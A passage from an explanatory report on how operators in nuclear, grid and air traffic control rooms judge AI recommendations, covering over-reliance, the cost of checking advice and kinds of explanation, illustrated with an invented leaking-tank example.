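# Explanation Quality and Operator Decisions on AI Recommendations in Safety-Critical Control Rooms

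## Control rooms, AI advisers and the case for explanations

A control room is where a small group of people monitors and directs a large technical process, such as a nuclear reactor, a chemical plant, a power grid or the air traffic over a region. Operators do this work and are responsible for its results. They include air traffic controllers and grid dispatchers as well as plant staff. Developers now offer them artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend what to do next. A system is advisory if its recommendations take effect only after an operator accepts them.

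Under many guidelines, each recommendation should come with an explanation of why the system made it, what it is based on or when it would be different. The explanation is meant to help the operator tell right advice from wrong. Whether it can do that depends a good deal on how operators work and how much time they have.

### What operators do

Operators spend much of a shift monitoring. They compare pressures, flows, voltages or aircraft positions with what they expect and make small adjustments. The harder work starts when something departs from normal. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) divides that work into four stages, following a method that the US nuclear regulator developed for analysing human error. Operators detect the problem through alarms or odd readings, assess the plant's condition, plan a response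 and carry it out.

Each stage has typical mistakes. Early on, an operator can miss the one alarm that matters or take a faulty sensor's reading for a real change in the plant. Later, the operator can mistake the cause, misjudge how much time is left or skip a step in a procedure. Alarms are particularly difficult because one fault can set off many. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, notes that process industries have struggled with such alarm floods for decades, and that operators often read the alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant.

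In a nuclear plant, operators use the diagnosis to choose a written procedure. Each abnormal operating procedure has entry conditions, and a large pressurised water reactor has so many procedures that it is hard to choose the correct one under time pressure. Operators often have to choose before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). A late or wrong choice can turn an abnormal situation into an emergency.

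Grid operators face a similar problem. They must balance generation and consumption at every moment, which in Europe keeps the frequency at 50 hertz. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account from the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, writes that control room staff have all the necessary data but often lack the time to analyse it. According to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US energy laboratory, operators who see an alarm or a contingency (such as the loss of a line or a generator) recall a similar case, run a study or simulation if they can, and then change the output of power stations or issue instructions.

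Operators rarely decide alone. In a typical nuclear control room, a supervisor directs the procedure while other operators work the controls and report back. In many air traffic centres, one controller talks to pilots while a colleague plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. So one crew member usually has to explain to another why they should or should not follow a recommendation.

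### Four levels of autonomy

How much an operator has to judge depends on what the AI system is allowed to do by itself. The safety consultancy Adelard proposed a four-level scale of this autonomy in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
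| Information | Supplies information or insight without suggesting an action | Interprets it and decides |
| Advice | Suggests actions | Reviews each suggestion and must actively accept it |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator | Oversees, and can intervene or veto |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex sequences across several systems | Has limited oversight |

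Advisory systems belong at the advice level. Adelard's category is somewhat wider because it also includes systems that only highlight an anomaly, such as a person on a security camera. Adelard warns that one product can span several levels.

Advice is harder to check than information. An operator can usually verify a retrieved fact by other means, such as opening the source document, but will find it much more difficult to know the range of advice a system might give and the reasons behind it. Adelard therefore considers it far more important that operators give the output the right weight when the system offers advice than when it provides information.

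### Where AI advice stands in 2026

The AI tools that US nuclear plants have adopted most widely this year are used to find documents. In August, Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the whole US fleet after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, standards and technical reports, and another searches records of operating experience. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also describes a tool for working through massive collections of documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which passes on reporting by IEEE Spectrum, states that by October nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted. It adds that the language models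 from Atomic Canyon and another start-up, Nuclearn, are kept well away from plant operations.

These assistants work at the information level and mostly outside what Bye calls the control loop, which consists of the functions, including operators, that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. An engineer who searches old event reports has time to check the results. Bye argues that if the same search tool fed live advice to the control room, it would need the same treatment as any other advisory system inside the loop. Some vendors are moving in that direction. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October that Nuclearn had announced AI-assisted decision support for operators that would draw on data from training simulators.

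Nuclear systems that diagnose the plant's state for the crew or recommend control actions are mostly still at the research stage. Cho and Lee designed one such display for a commercial plant. It shows several candidate diagnoses with a confidence level for each, the variables behind them, how well the entry conditions of the matching procedure fit, and the time left before a trip. Their paper describes the design but reports no trial with operators. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the United States. That experiment tested control rather than advice to operators.

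Power grids are further along. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes AI agents that the California grid operator runs in production to review requests to take generators and lines out of service. Each night, the agents review more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, so the figures are not independent. Reviewers also have more time to check next-day outages than operators have during a live disturbance. In Germany, a Fraunhofer institute has presented GridCompanion, an assistant that, according to VDE (2026), supports control room staff in their analyses without intervening in the grid. The transmission company TenneT already has a decision support tool, GridOptions, in its control room.

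Swissgrid's Optimizer has moved from advice to limited control on Adelard's scale. It began as a tool that recommended which reserve power to activate, but operators hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into what Steiner calls an autopilot, which selects and activates the reserves itself while operators regularly check the results.

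The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen the start-up Air Space Intelligence to supply air traffic planning software called SMART. The FAA announced in June that the software would predict traffic flows and possible conflicts. Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026) reports that one of the company's tools offers solutions to controllers, so its output is advice. The FAA planned to begin initial operations in the fall of 2026. Its *SMART One Pager* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

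### An invented example: the falling tank level

In this invented case, a tank in a chemical plant supplies cooling water through a line to other equipment. Water normally enters and leaves at the same rate, so the level is steady. Then the level reading starts to fall by 2 centimetres a minute. The tank has a cross-section of 5 square metres, so if the reading is correct, the tank is losing 6 cubic metres an hour. An advisory system recommends isolating the line, giving a leak as the reason. The reading is 40 centimetres above the level at which the pump would run dry, so the operator has about 20 minutes.

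The level transmitter, which measures the level and sends it to the control room, may be faulty. In that case there is no leak, and isolating the line would cut off the cooling unnecessarily. The operator can check this in two ways. A second transmitter, with its own connection to the tank, should show the same fall if the water level is really dropping. A flow balance compares the flow into the line with the flow out of its far end. The two flows differ by about 6 cubic metres an hour if the line leaks and match if only the transmitter has failed.

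Cho and Lee list sensitivity to faulty instruments among the barriers to using AI diagnosis in nuclear plants. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a more encouraging case, in which a system at Argonne National Laboratory diagnosed a faulty sensor in a test facility for reactor components and explained the problem to operators. The engineers took this to show that people can trust the system in complex plants. One correct diagnosis is weak evidence for that, and it doesn't show what operators would do when the system is wrong.

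### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or refuse it. For the tank this gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right: the line leaks | Appropriate reliance. The leak stops. | Under-reliance. The tank goes on draining. |
| Advice is wrong: the transmitter is faulty | Over-reliance. The equipment loses its cooling for nothing. | Appropriate reliance. Cooling continues and the crew repairs the transmitter. |

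Reliance means acting on the advice. It is appropriate when operators accept right advice and refuse wrong advice. Under-reliance is refusing or ignoring right advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice that the operator could have known to refuse. If the second transmitter were out of service and the line had no flow meters, an operator who followed wrong advice to isolate the line would not be over-relying, because no operator could have avoided the mistake. The remedy would be to improve the plant's instruments or the AI system.

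Adelard lists several causes of both errors. People over-rely on a system when they assume that it works equally well on all inputs or has considered everything they know, when they doubt their own ability to do a complex task, or when good results on easy cases have built up their trust. They under-rely after many false alarms, or after seeing the system fail early at something that looked simple. Swissgrid's operators left the Optimizer largely unused, but low use does not by itself prove under-reliance, and Steiner does not report how often the recommendations they passed over were right.

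Overall success rates can mislead as well. Bye mentions AI engineers who speak of correct answers 94% of the time, and points out that nuclear process control demands failure rates of around one in a million. Suppose that 94 of 100 recommendations are right, and that operators accept 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. They then decide correctly in about 78 cases and accept three wrong recommendations. If an explanation raises acceptance to 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, correct decisions rise to about 90, but accepted errors rise to nearly five. These acceptance rates are made up, but with any system that is usually right, making operators more willing to accept its advice can raise the overall success rate while adding to the errors that do damage. The overall rate is therefore the wrong measure for a plant where one wrong action can do serious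 damage.

### The argument for explanations

An operator who must answer for a decision needs grounds to refuse a recommendation. If the system recommends isolating the line without giving a reason, the operator can either rely on its track record, which shows how often it has been right but not whether it is right this time, or redo the whole diagnosis in 20 minutes while other alarms come in. An explanation can shorten that work. If the display shows that the recommendation rests on one level transmitter, the operator knows which instrument to doubt and where to look next, and can tell the rest of the crew something specific.

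Cho and Lee argue that an AI diagnosis has value only when an operator can interpret it, judge its credibility and act on it in the time available. Explanations also matter for responsibility. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a key concept, and Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight. It is hard to see how it could be, because if operators cannot tell good advice from bad, their acceptance is a formality. They also carry the blame for decisions they had no real means of judging.

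Adelard holds that an explanation is likely to be appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current "explainable" AI methods do not meet this standard. It also doubts that a model trained on data, without a real model of the plant, can meaningfully explain its own behaviour. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, and it applies most strongly to explanations of a model's inner reasoning. In the tank example, the most useful information is which transmitter supplied the reading and whether the second one agrees with it, which ordinary software can record.

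However, an explanation may persuade operators without informing them. A fluent account of how a leak would cause the displayed fall in tank level sounds like evidence of a leak, but it would read the same if the level transmitter had failed and the tank were full.

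## What an operator needs in order to judge a recommendation

An explanation helps with only some of the steps in judging a recommendation. In the tank example, the operator has about 20 minutes to notice that the advice to isolate the line may be wrong, find out whether the line is leaking, decide, and act. This requires things an explanation cannot supply, such as a second instrument and permission to refuse.

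### From first doubt to action

Adelard divides the handling of AI errors into activities that run from the first suspicion to a permanent repair. They fit into five steps.

| Step | Adelard's term | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something may be wrong | Problem detection | The level is falling as if from a leak, but nobody has reported water on the floor. |
| Seeking evidence | Error investigation | The operator reads the second transmitter and compares the flows at the two ends of the line. |
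| Deciding whether the advice is wrong | Error detection | The flows match, so the line is not leaking and the operator refuses. |
| Finding the cause | Error explanation | A technician finds that the first transmitter has drifted. |
| Acting | Error control and error correction | The crew keeps the cooling running and replaces the transmitter. |

Operators can easily miss the first step, which is noticing a problem. Adelard points out that this depends heavily on experience, and that a wrong but highly plausible output may have no visible symptoms. In the tank example, the display and the explanation both indicate a leak, so the operator's doubt has to come from elsewhere, such as the dry floor or the memory of the same transmitter drifting last winter. Adelard therefore wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel they should, even if the investigation then finds nothing wrong.

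An operator can refuse advice without knowing why it is wrong. For example, matching flows are enough reason to reject advice to close a line. The cause matters afterwards, because a faulty transmitter will keep sending bad readings to the advisory system, which will then give more wrong advice.

Adelard also separates controlling an error, which stops the harm, from correcting it, which keeps the error from happening again. A crew can correct a faulty transmitter by replacing it. If the fault lies in the AI model, the developer has to change the model or its training data, and Adelard warns that this alters the model's behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors. In the meantime, operators have to work with a system they know is wrong in some situations.

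### Evidence from outside the AI system

The operator needs evidence from outside the AI system to find out whether the line is leaking. A clear graph of the falling level may be accurate and faithful to what the system did, but if its data come from the transmitter that prompted the advice, it cannot show whether that transmitter is working.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the advice. Its main example is an AI system that answers whether a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Someone who sees only the word "yes" must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. The walls are independent evidence because the AI system did not produce them.

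Most explanations do not let the user check whether a recommendation is right. Fok and Weld describe a system that judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. The highlighted words may all be favourable even though the reviewer eventually calls the film terrible. The highlights show what the system weighed, but the user has to read the whole review to know whether the system was right. In a control room, a list of the sensor readings that contributed most to a diagnosis has the same weakness.

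Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did better in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's advice and a confidence score also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results when they did so. None of the 29 tasks came from a control room.

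Verifying that an action is the best one is harder than verifying that it would work. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI system recommends the nearest. A path drawn to that exit shows that people can reach it but not that the other two are farther away. They expect the explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to each exit, although they did not test this. Much of the advice operators receive also selects one option from several, such as which power station should reduce its output or which of two aircraft should turn. An explanation that covers only the recommended action gives the operator no way to check that it is better than the alternatives.

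Fok and Weld also hold that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. An explanation that does not match how the system reached its answer is good enough if it leads the operator to evidence that settles the question. A printout of a large model's numerical weights is faithful but useless for finding that evidence. This view seems right for one decision about one tank, but it is less convincing for operators who work with the same system for years. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help such operators learn what the system can and cannot do.

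### Time and the cost of checking

Evidence is useful only if the operator can get it in time. Suppose the operator has 20 minutes, isolating the line takes 5, and a colleague needs 12 to walk to the tank and read a gauge there. That leaves 3 minutes to spare. If the operator spends 4 minutes reading an excellent explanation before sending the colleague, only 4 minutes will remain when the gauge reading arrives, which is too little time to isolate the line.

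Even when there is enough time, checking a recommendation takes attention away from other alarms. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the attention a check takes against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this view, people choose to over-rely on AI when checking doesn't seem worth the attention, and designers can influence that choice. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed over-reliance to bias or misplaced trust.

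The idea can be written as a simple rule. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the operator believes it, that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would expose the error, L is the loss that the operator would then avoid, and c is the cost of the check in the same units as L. Some invented numbers show how it works.

| Situation | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Does checking pay? |
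|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good check is available | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| The check rarely exposes an error | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | No |
| The operator believes the system is almost always right | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 | No |

An explanation can change most of these numbers. If it identifies the transmitter behind the advice, the operator knows what to compare the advice with, so d rises and c falls. If it is merely persuasive, it lowers only the operator's estimate of p. If the operator comes to believe that only 1% of the advice is wrong when the true figure is still 5%, the operator stops checking, and each skipped check saves 10 but gives up an expected gain of 40.

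The rule also shows why operators may stop checking a reliable system. With d at 0.8 and L at 1,000, a check that costs 10 is worthwhile only if the operator believes that more than 1.25% of the recommendations are wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, the check has to cost less than 0.8 to be worthwhile. Designers can bring the cost closer to that level by showing the second transmitter's reading next to the recommendation, so that the operator can check it at a glance.

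#### How people behave in experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants. People had to pick the true exit from four in a maze, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Showing them the system's path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small ones, which people could easily solve alone. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

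The form of the explanation also mattered. A written list of turns (left, up, right and so on) was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it took so much effort. In the group of 15 people who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, no one accepted a wrong answer. Over-reliance also fell when participants could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In the last study, people were willing to give up about 17 more credits of pay, out of 100, to have the explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one.

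These results support the rule, but the test conditions favored it. Whenever the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error. The researchers call these explanations "perfect" and note that real AI systems do not provide them. The stakes were also low, and the participants were not experts.

In a task closer to practical work, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The documents behind the verdict were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on them. Much of the difference is plausibly because checking took less effort. People who trusted the system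 more tended to use the documents less, as the rule predicts for a lower p, although the correlation was weak.

The explanations in this experiment did not measurably change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the documents. Of those who got no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55 to 57% of those who got one. If operators likewise rely on an explanation instead of checking the second transmitter, they will miss errors that only that transmitter can reveal.

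Raising the stakes does not reliably make people better at checking AI advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 participants diagnose an invented disease from images of imaginary creatures, with AI advice that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could lose a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other could lose £1.50 and read that it was mild. The high-stakes group spent longer on decisions made with AI advice but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the wrong advice.

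This need not contradict the rule. In the maze, people could trace a path, so a greater L gave them a reason to use a method that worked. Johnson's participants had no explanation and no easy way to confirm a diagnosis, so d was probably low, and thinking longer gave them no new evidence. But the study was small, and both groups rated the task equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher.

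*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for US nuclear plants, found mixed results on the effects of risk. In some studies, people facing more risk spent longer verifying and were more accurate. In others, they relied more on automation or used it less. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the cost-benefit account can explain why explanations sometimes fail to help, but argues that it is too limited to apply to explanations in human-AI collaboration generally.

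#### What the rule leaves out

A check can also be wrong. Suppose it makes correct advice look wrong 5% of the time, and refusing correct advice also causes a loss of 1,000. Since 95% of the advice is correct, the expected loss from these false alarms is 0.95 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 47.5. That is more than the 40 gained by catching real errors, so an operator who acted on every result would do better not to check. A flow balance with badly calibrated meters could have this effect.

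The rule also treats c as fixed, while in a control room it rises as the deadline approaches and more alarms come in. It leaves out the practice operators gain from checking over time, and their better idea of how often the system is wrong. It also assumes the operator bears the same losses as the plant. An operator who would be blamed for a delay but not for following the system has a much smaller L than the people who live nearby.

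The average loss is also a poor guide when an error could be catastrophic. Operators cannot estimate the probability p well for events they have never seen, and a small mistake in p matters a great deal when the loss L is enormous. For such actions, it makes more sense for the procedure to require the check than to let each operator decide whether to do it.

### The skill to do the task unaided

A check exposes an error only if the operator can interpret the result. In the tank example, the two flow meters may differ by 1 cubic metre an hour even when nothing is wrong. An operator who has often calculated flow balances knows that this is normal and that a difference of 6 is not. An operator without that knowledge could follow an explanation's correct advice to compare the flows and still be unable to tell whether the difference matters.

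Adelard argues that operators who take responsibility for AI output need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Fok and Weld similarly argue that people can check a proposed path through a maze only because they know what makes a path valid. But Adelard notes that companies may want advisory systems so that they can employ cheaper, less skilled operators, who are the least able to recognise bad advice.

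Adelard lists other competences, including understanding data, knowing how AI systems work and fail, and reasoning about the ethics of their use. It takes the list from existing literature and calls for research to define what operators need. In the 20 minutes before the pump runs dry, knowing the plant and this AI system's weaknesses probably helps the operator more than a general education in computing.

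Yamani and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that people with more expertise in their task and a better understanding of the AI system tended to trust it more. That could be because they knew when the system worked, but greater trust alone does not show that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Knowing where the system fails

Operators cannot check everything, so they need to know when a check is most likely to find an error. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but makes mistakes in snow. Experienced photographers usually leave it on but override it in snow.

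The cost-benefit rule shows how useful this kind of knowledge can be. Suppose one recommendation in ten comes while an instrument is under maintenance, and 41% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%. An operator who knows only that rate will check every recommendation. One who knows about the maintenance problem will check only the tenth made during maintenance and still catch about two-thirds of all the errors.

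Air traffic controllers already work this way with their present tools. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report on an ethnography of UK air traffic control, a study of people in their normal surroundings. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, and searched the transcripts for common themes. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents to manage aircraft.

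Air traffic controllers work in groups called watches, whose members share the same shifts. They learn to trust each other's skills by working together and regularly seeing whether a colleague is reliable. When an aircraft passes from one controller's sector to another's, the two agree on the heading and altitude it will have at the boundary. The profession regards handing it over differently as bad controlling.

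Trust in tools also comes from experience, the controller's own and that of colleagues. Controllers observe how others use a tool, ask why and pass on tips, and different watches use the same equipment in somewhat different ways. One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and took extra care in situations where it had misled them before.

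Procter and Rouncefield call such knowledge "trust contours", by which they mean that controllers trust the same tool more in some circumstances than in others, and keep adjusting that trust. They conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect, provided that controllers can recognise when it is unreliable and know a way around the problem. An explanation can support this if it helps controllers connect the system's behaviour with the circumstances. Controllers who do not know the tool's weak spots may rely on a clear explanation when they should ignore it.

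The study shows how controllers believe they handle imperfect tools. It did not measure how often they ignored real alerts, and because it covered the tools now in use, it provides little evidence about AI advice. Controllers can learn the weaknesses of a tool that keeps failing in the same recognisable situations. But machine-learning models may fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person, and an update can change where they fail. After each update, operators would need to be told which of their old habits no longer apply.

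### An alternative and the authority to choose it

Refusing advice doesn't solve the original problem. Even if the operator finds a flaw in the reasons for isolating the line, the level reading is still falling and somebody has to decide what to do. Fok and Weld point out that a faulty explanation can accompany a correct answer, and that even a person who allows for this has to solve the problem from scratch. With 4 minutes left and no other plan, an operator may well accept advice they distrust.

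Adelard likewise argues that human supervision in general works only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state. A safety driver in a self-driving car has to see that the car is driving dangerously and have time to stop it. For the tank, a workable alternative might be a backup water supply that keeps the equipment cool while a technician tests the transmitter. Adelard also recommends that the software let users adjust an output or return to an earlier state they trust.

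The operator also needs permission to reject a recommendation. Adelard's list of activities includes reporting a suspected error to someone who can act on it, because the person who notices the error often cannot. In a nuclear control room, the operator may have to convince a supervisor. An explanation that names the transmitter gives the operator a specific objection to raise, but the objection does not help if the supervisor has orders to follow the system unless someone can prove it wrong.

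Adelard warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink" that takes the blame for AI errors that were hard to detect. The risk is greatest where operators must justify every refusal in writing but can accept a recommendation with one click. Adelard suggests that organisations document who is responsible for which task when they deploy a system. In the tank example, the plant could state in advance that the operator may keep the line open whenever the two transmitters disagree, without waiting for the supervisor's approval.

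## Kinds of explanation and what each lets an operator check

Software can explain a recommendation by listing the rules it applied, estimating how much each reading mattered, describing what would have changed the advice, comparing several actions or putting its reasons into sentences. These explanations answer different questions, and any of them can look sound when the advice is wrong.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Error it can leave hidden |
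|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Which rules and conditions led to this advice? | A missing rule, or a false reading that met a condition |
| Causal model | What could cause these readings, and what would each action do? | A cause that the model does not contain |
| Feature attribution or heat map | How much did each input affect the result? | A false input |
| Counterfactual or contrast | What would have changed the advice, or why this action and not that one? | A false reading, or a better action outside the comparison |
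| Options with evidence | What speaks for and against each action? | A better action missing from the list |
| Text from a language model | Why, in plain words? | A plausible reason that is untrue |

### Rule traces and causal models

A rule trace is a record of the rules a program applied. Engineers write the rules in advance, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". For the tank, one rule might be that if the level falls by more than 1 centimetre a minute while the inflow is normal, the line is leaking. Another might be that any leaking line should be isolated. The operator sees both rules and the readings that met their conditions. The program did nothing else, so the trace is a complete account of how it reached the advice.

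The operator can compare each condition in the trace with the plant and judge whether the rule makes sense. But the trace cannot show that a rule is missing. If the engineers forgot to write a rule comparing the two transmitters, a faulty one will satisfy the leak rule and the trace will show nothing wrong.

A causal model describes how one thing in the plant affects another. Software can use it to work back from readings to possible causes and forward from an action to its results. An influence diagram is a causal model that also contains the available actions and the costs of the outcomes. Each plant variable has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the variables that affect it. The software uses the current readings to calculate how likely each outcome is under each action, then recommends the action with the lowest expected cost.

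Suppose the estimated probability of a leak is 0.90. Isolating the line costs 200 in lost cooling whether or not it leaks, and leaving a leaking line open costs 500. The expected cost of leaving it open is 0.90 × 500, or 450, so the software recommends isolating it. The advice would change if the leak probability fell below 0.40. An operator who sees these numbers can question the costs as well as the diagnosis. If the equipment is in a critical phase today and losing its cooling would cost 600, leaving the line open is better even though it probably leaks.

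Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built an adviser of this type for a simulated chemical plant. One of its tasks is to protect a tank that can explode if the pressure is too high and implode if it is too low. A flow of nitrogen regulates the pressure. The diagram calculates the pressure using the gas law, covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, and assigns an explosion a cost of about $1 million.

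The advisory software finds faults by looking for contradictions between expected and measured values. Under automatic control, the nitrogen flow should be about 4 cubic metres an hour. If the measured flow is much lower, the software assumes a fault, such as a failed control valve, and checks whether that removes the contradiction. For a failed control valve, it recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error, suggests a single value, in this case 5.6, and the software ignores any suggestion outside the range. The operator sees the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps.

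The diagram gives reasons for the range but not for 5.6, so an operator can't use it to find out why 4.5 would be worse. A diagnosis that fits the readings may also be wrong. In one scenario, the software first diagnoses a control valve fault, which fits the readings available at the time. Ten seconds later the flow is still low, and the software changes its diagnosis to a fault in the primary nitrogen system and recommends the backup. The software also can't diagnose a fault that its designers left out, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered it infeasible to model the entire process.

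### Feature attributions and heat maps

Models that learn from data often contain no rules or causes that a person could read. Developers commonly explain them with feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. The operator usually sees these numbers as a bar chart. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research consortium, describes a power plant dashboard that uses attribution to help staff trace an anomaly to the equipment concerned.

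Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a group fairly among its members. In this use, the members are the model's inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

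Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the result when the model has only those inputs. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

Suppose the tank's advisory system uses two readings, the level from the first transmitter and the flow from a meter at the tank's outlet. The level is falling. The flow is slightly higher than usual, which may mean a leak or only that the equipment is using more water.

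| Readings available | Estimated leak probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Level only | 0.60 |
| Flow only | 0.20 |
| Level and flow | 0.90 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each counts for half. The level raises the probability by 0.50 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.60) and by 0.70 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.90). Its share is the average, 0.60. The flow adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The two shares sum to 0.80, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

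The long bar for level and the short bar for flow show the operator that the diagnosis rests mainly on the level reading, but not whether the level transmitter is faulty. If the transmitter has drifted and the tank is actually full, the model receives the same two numbers as it would if the reading were correct, so the bars are identical. Only an independent check can show whether the reading is wrong, and the chart doesn't indicate that one is needed.

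Operators can also easily misread each bar as the effect of removing that input. Removing the level reading would lower the probability by 0.70, not the 0.60 shown, and removing the flow reading would lower it by 0.30, not 0.20. The figures differ because the two readings together add 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the formula splits the extra equally between them. With the costs given earlier, the advice changes if the probability falls below 0.40. The operator therefore cannot see from the bars that losing the level reading would reverse the advice, while losing the flow reading would not.

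Real models have more inputs, and each added input doubles the number of groups. Twenty inputs give more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. Developers also have to decide what value replaces a missing reading, such as an average, and different choices produce different bars. Checking whether the bars are faithful to the model requires separate tests.

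Even accurate attributions may be of little use to operators. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project, ARTIMATION, that showed air traffic controllers bar charts of the factors that increased or reduced a predicted take-off delay. Controllers criticised all three attribution methods the project tried because the charts did not convey why the factors mattered for their work. The EXPLAIN Project gives a likely reason, which is that attributions often rely on correlations, while operators think about causes. A pump's power use might get a long bar because it tends to change when a line leaks, although adjusting the pump would not stop the leak.

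A heat map shows attributions as colours on an image. On another of the consortium's dashboards, it marks the parts of a circuit board photograph that most influenced the verdict that the board is defective. A bright patch shows the inspector where to look but not what is wrong, so the dashboard also displays a picture of a compliant component for comparison.

Air traffic researchers have also used the name "heat map" for a different display. ARTIMATION's version uses green and red areas on the screen to mark good and bad solutions that the algorithm explored. It helps a controller compare manoeuvres but does not show which inputs mattered.

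### Counterfactuals and contrasts

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to different advice. Software finds one by altering the inputs and running the model again until the advice changes, usually looking for the smallest alteration that is enough. For the tank, it might read:

> Isolate the line. If the level reading had been steady, the estimated leak probability would have been 0.05 and the advice would have been to leave the line open.

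This is more useful to the operator than the bar chart because it shows that a fault in one transmitter would be enough to make the advice wrong. It does not show whether that transmitter is working. The software can vary only the inputs the model receives, so if the second transmitter is not among them, no counterfactual will include it. When several counterfactuals are true, the one the software displays influences which instrument the operator checks.

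The power plant dashboard uses a related idea. When it flags an anomaly, it plots the expected signal next to the actual one. According to the EXPLAIN Project, the operators' existing systems didn't show this comparison, so operators had to make it by hand. The dashboard also retrieves similar past events, and operators particularly liked the idea of linking these to logbook entries that suggest solutions. However, similar readings can have different causes, so an earlier drop in the tank level may have come from a real leak even if the current one does not.

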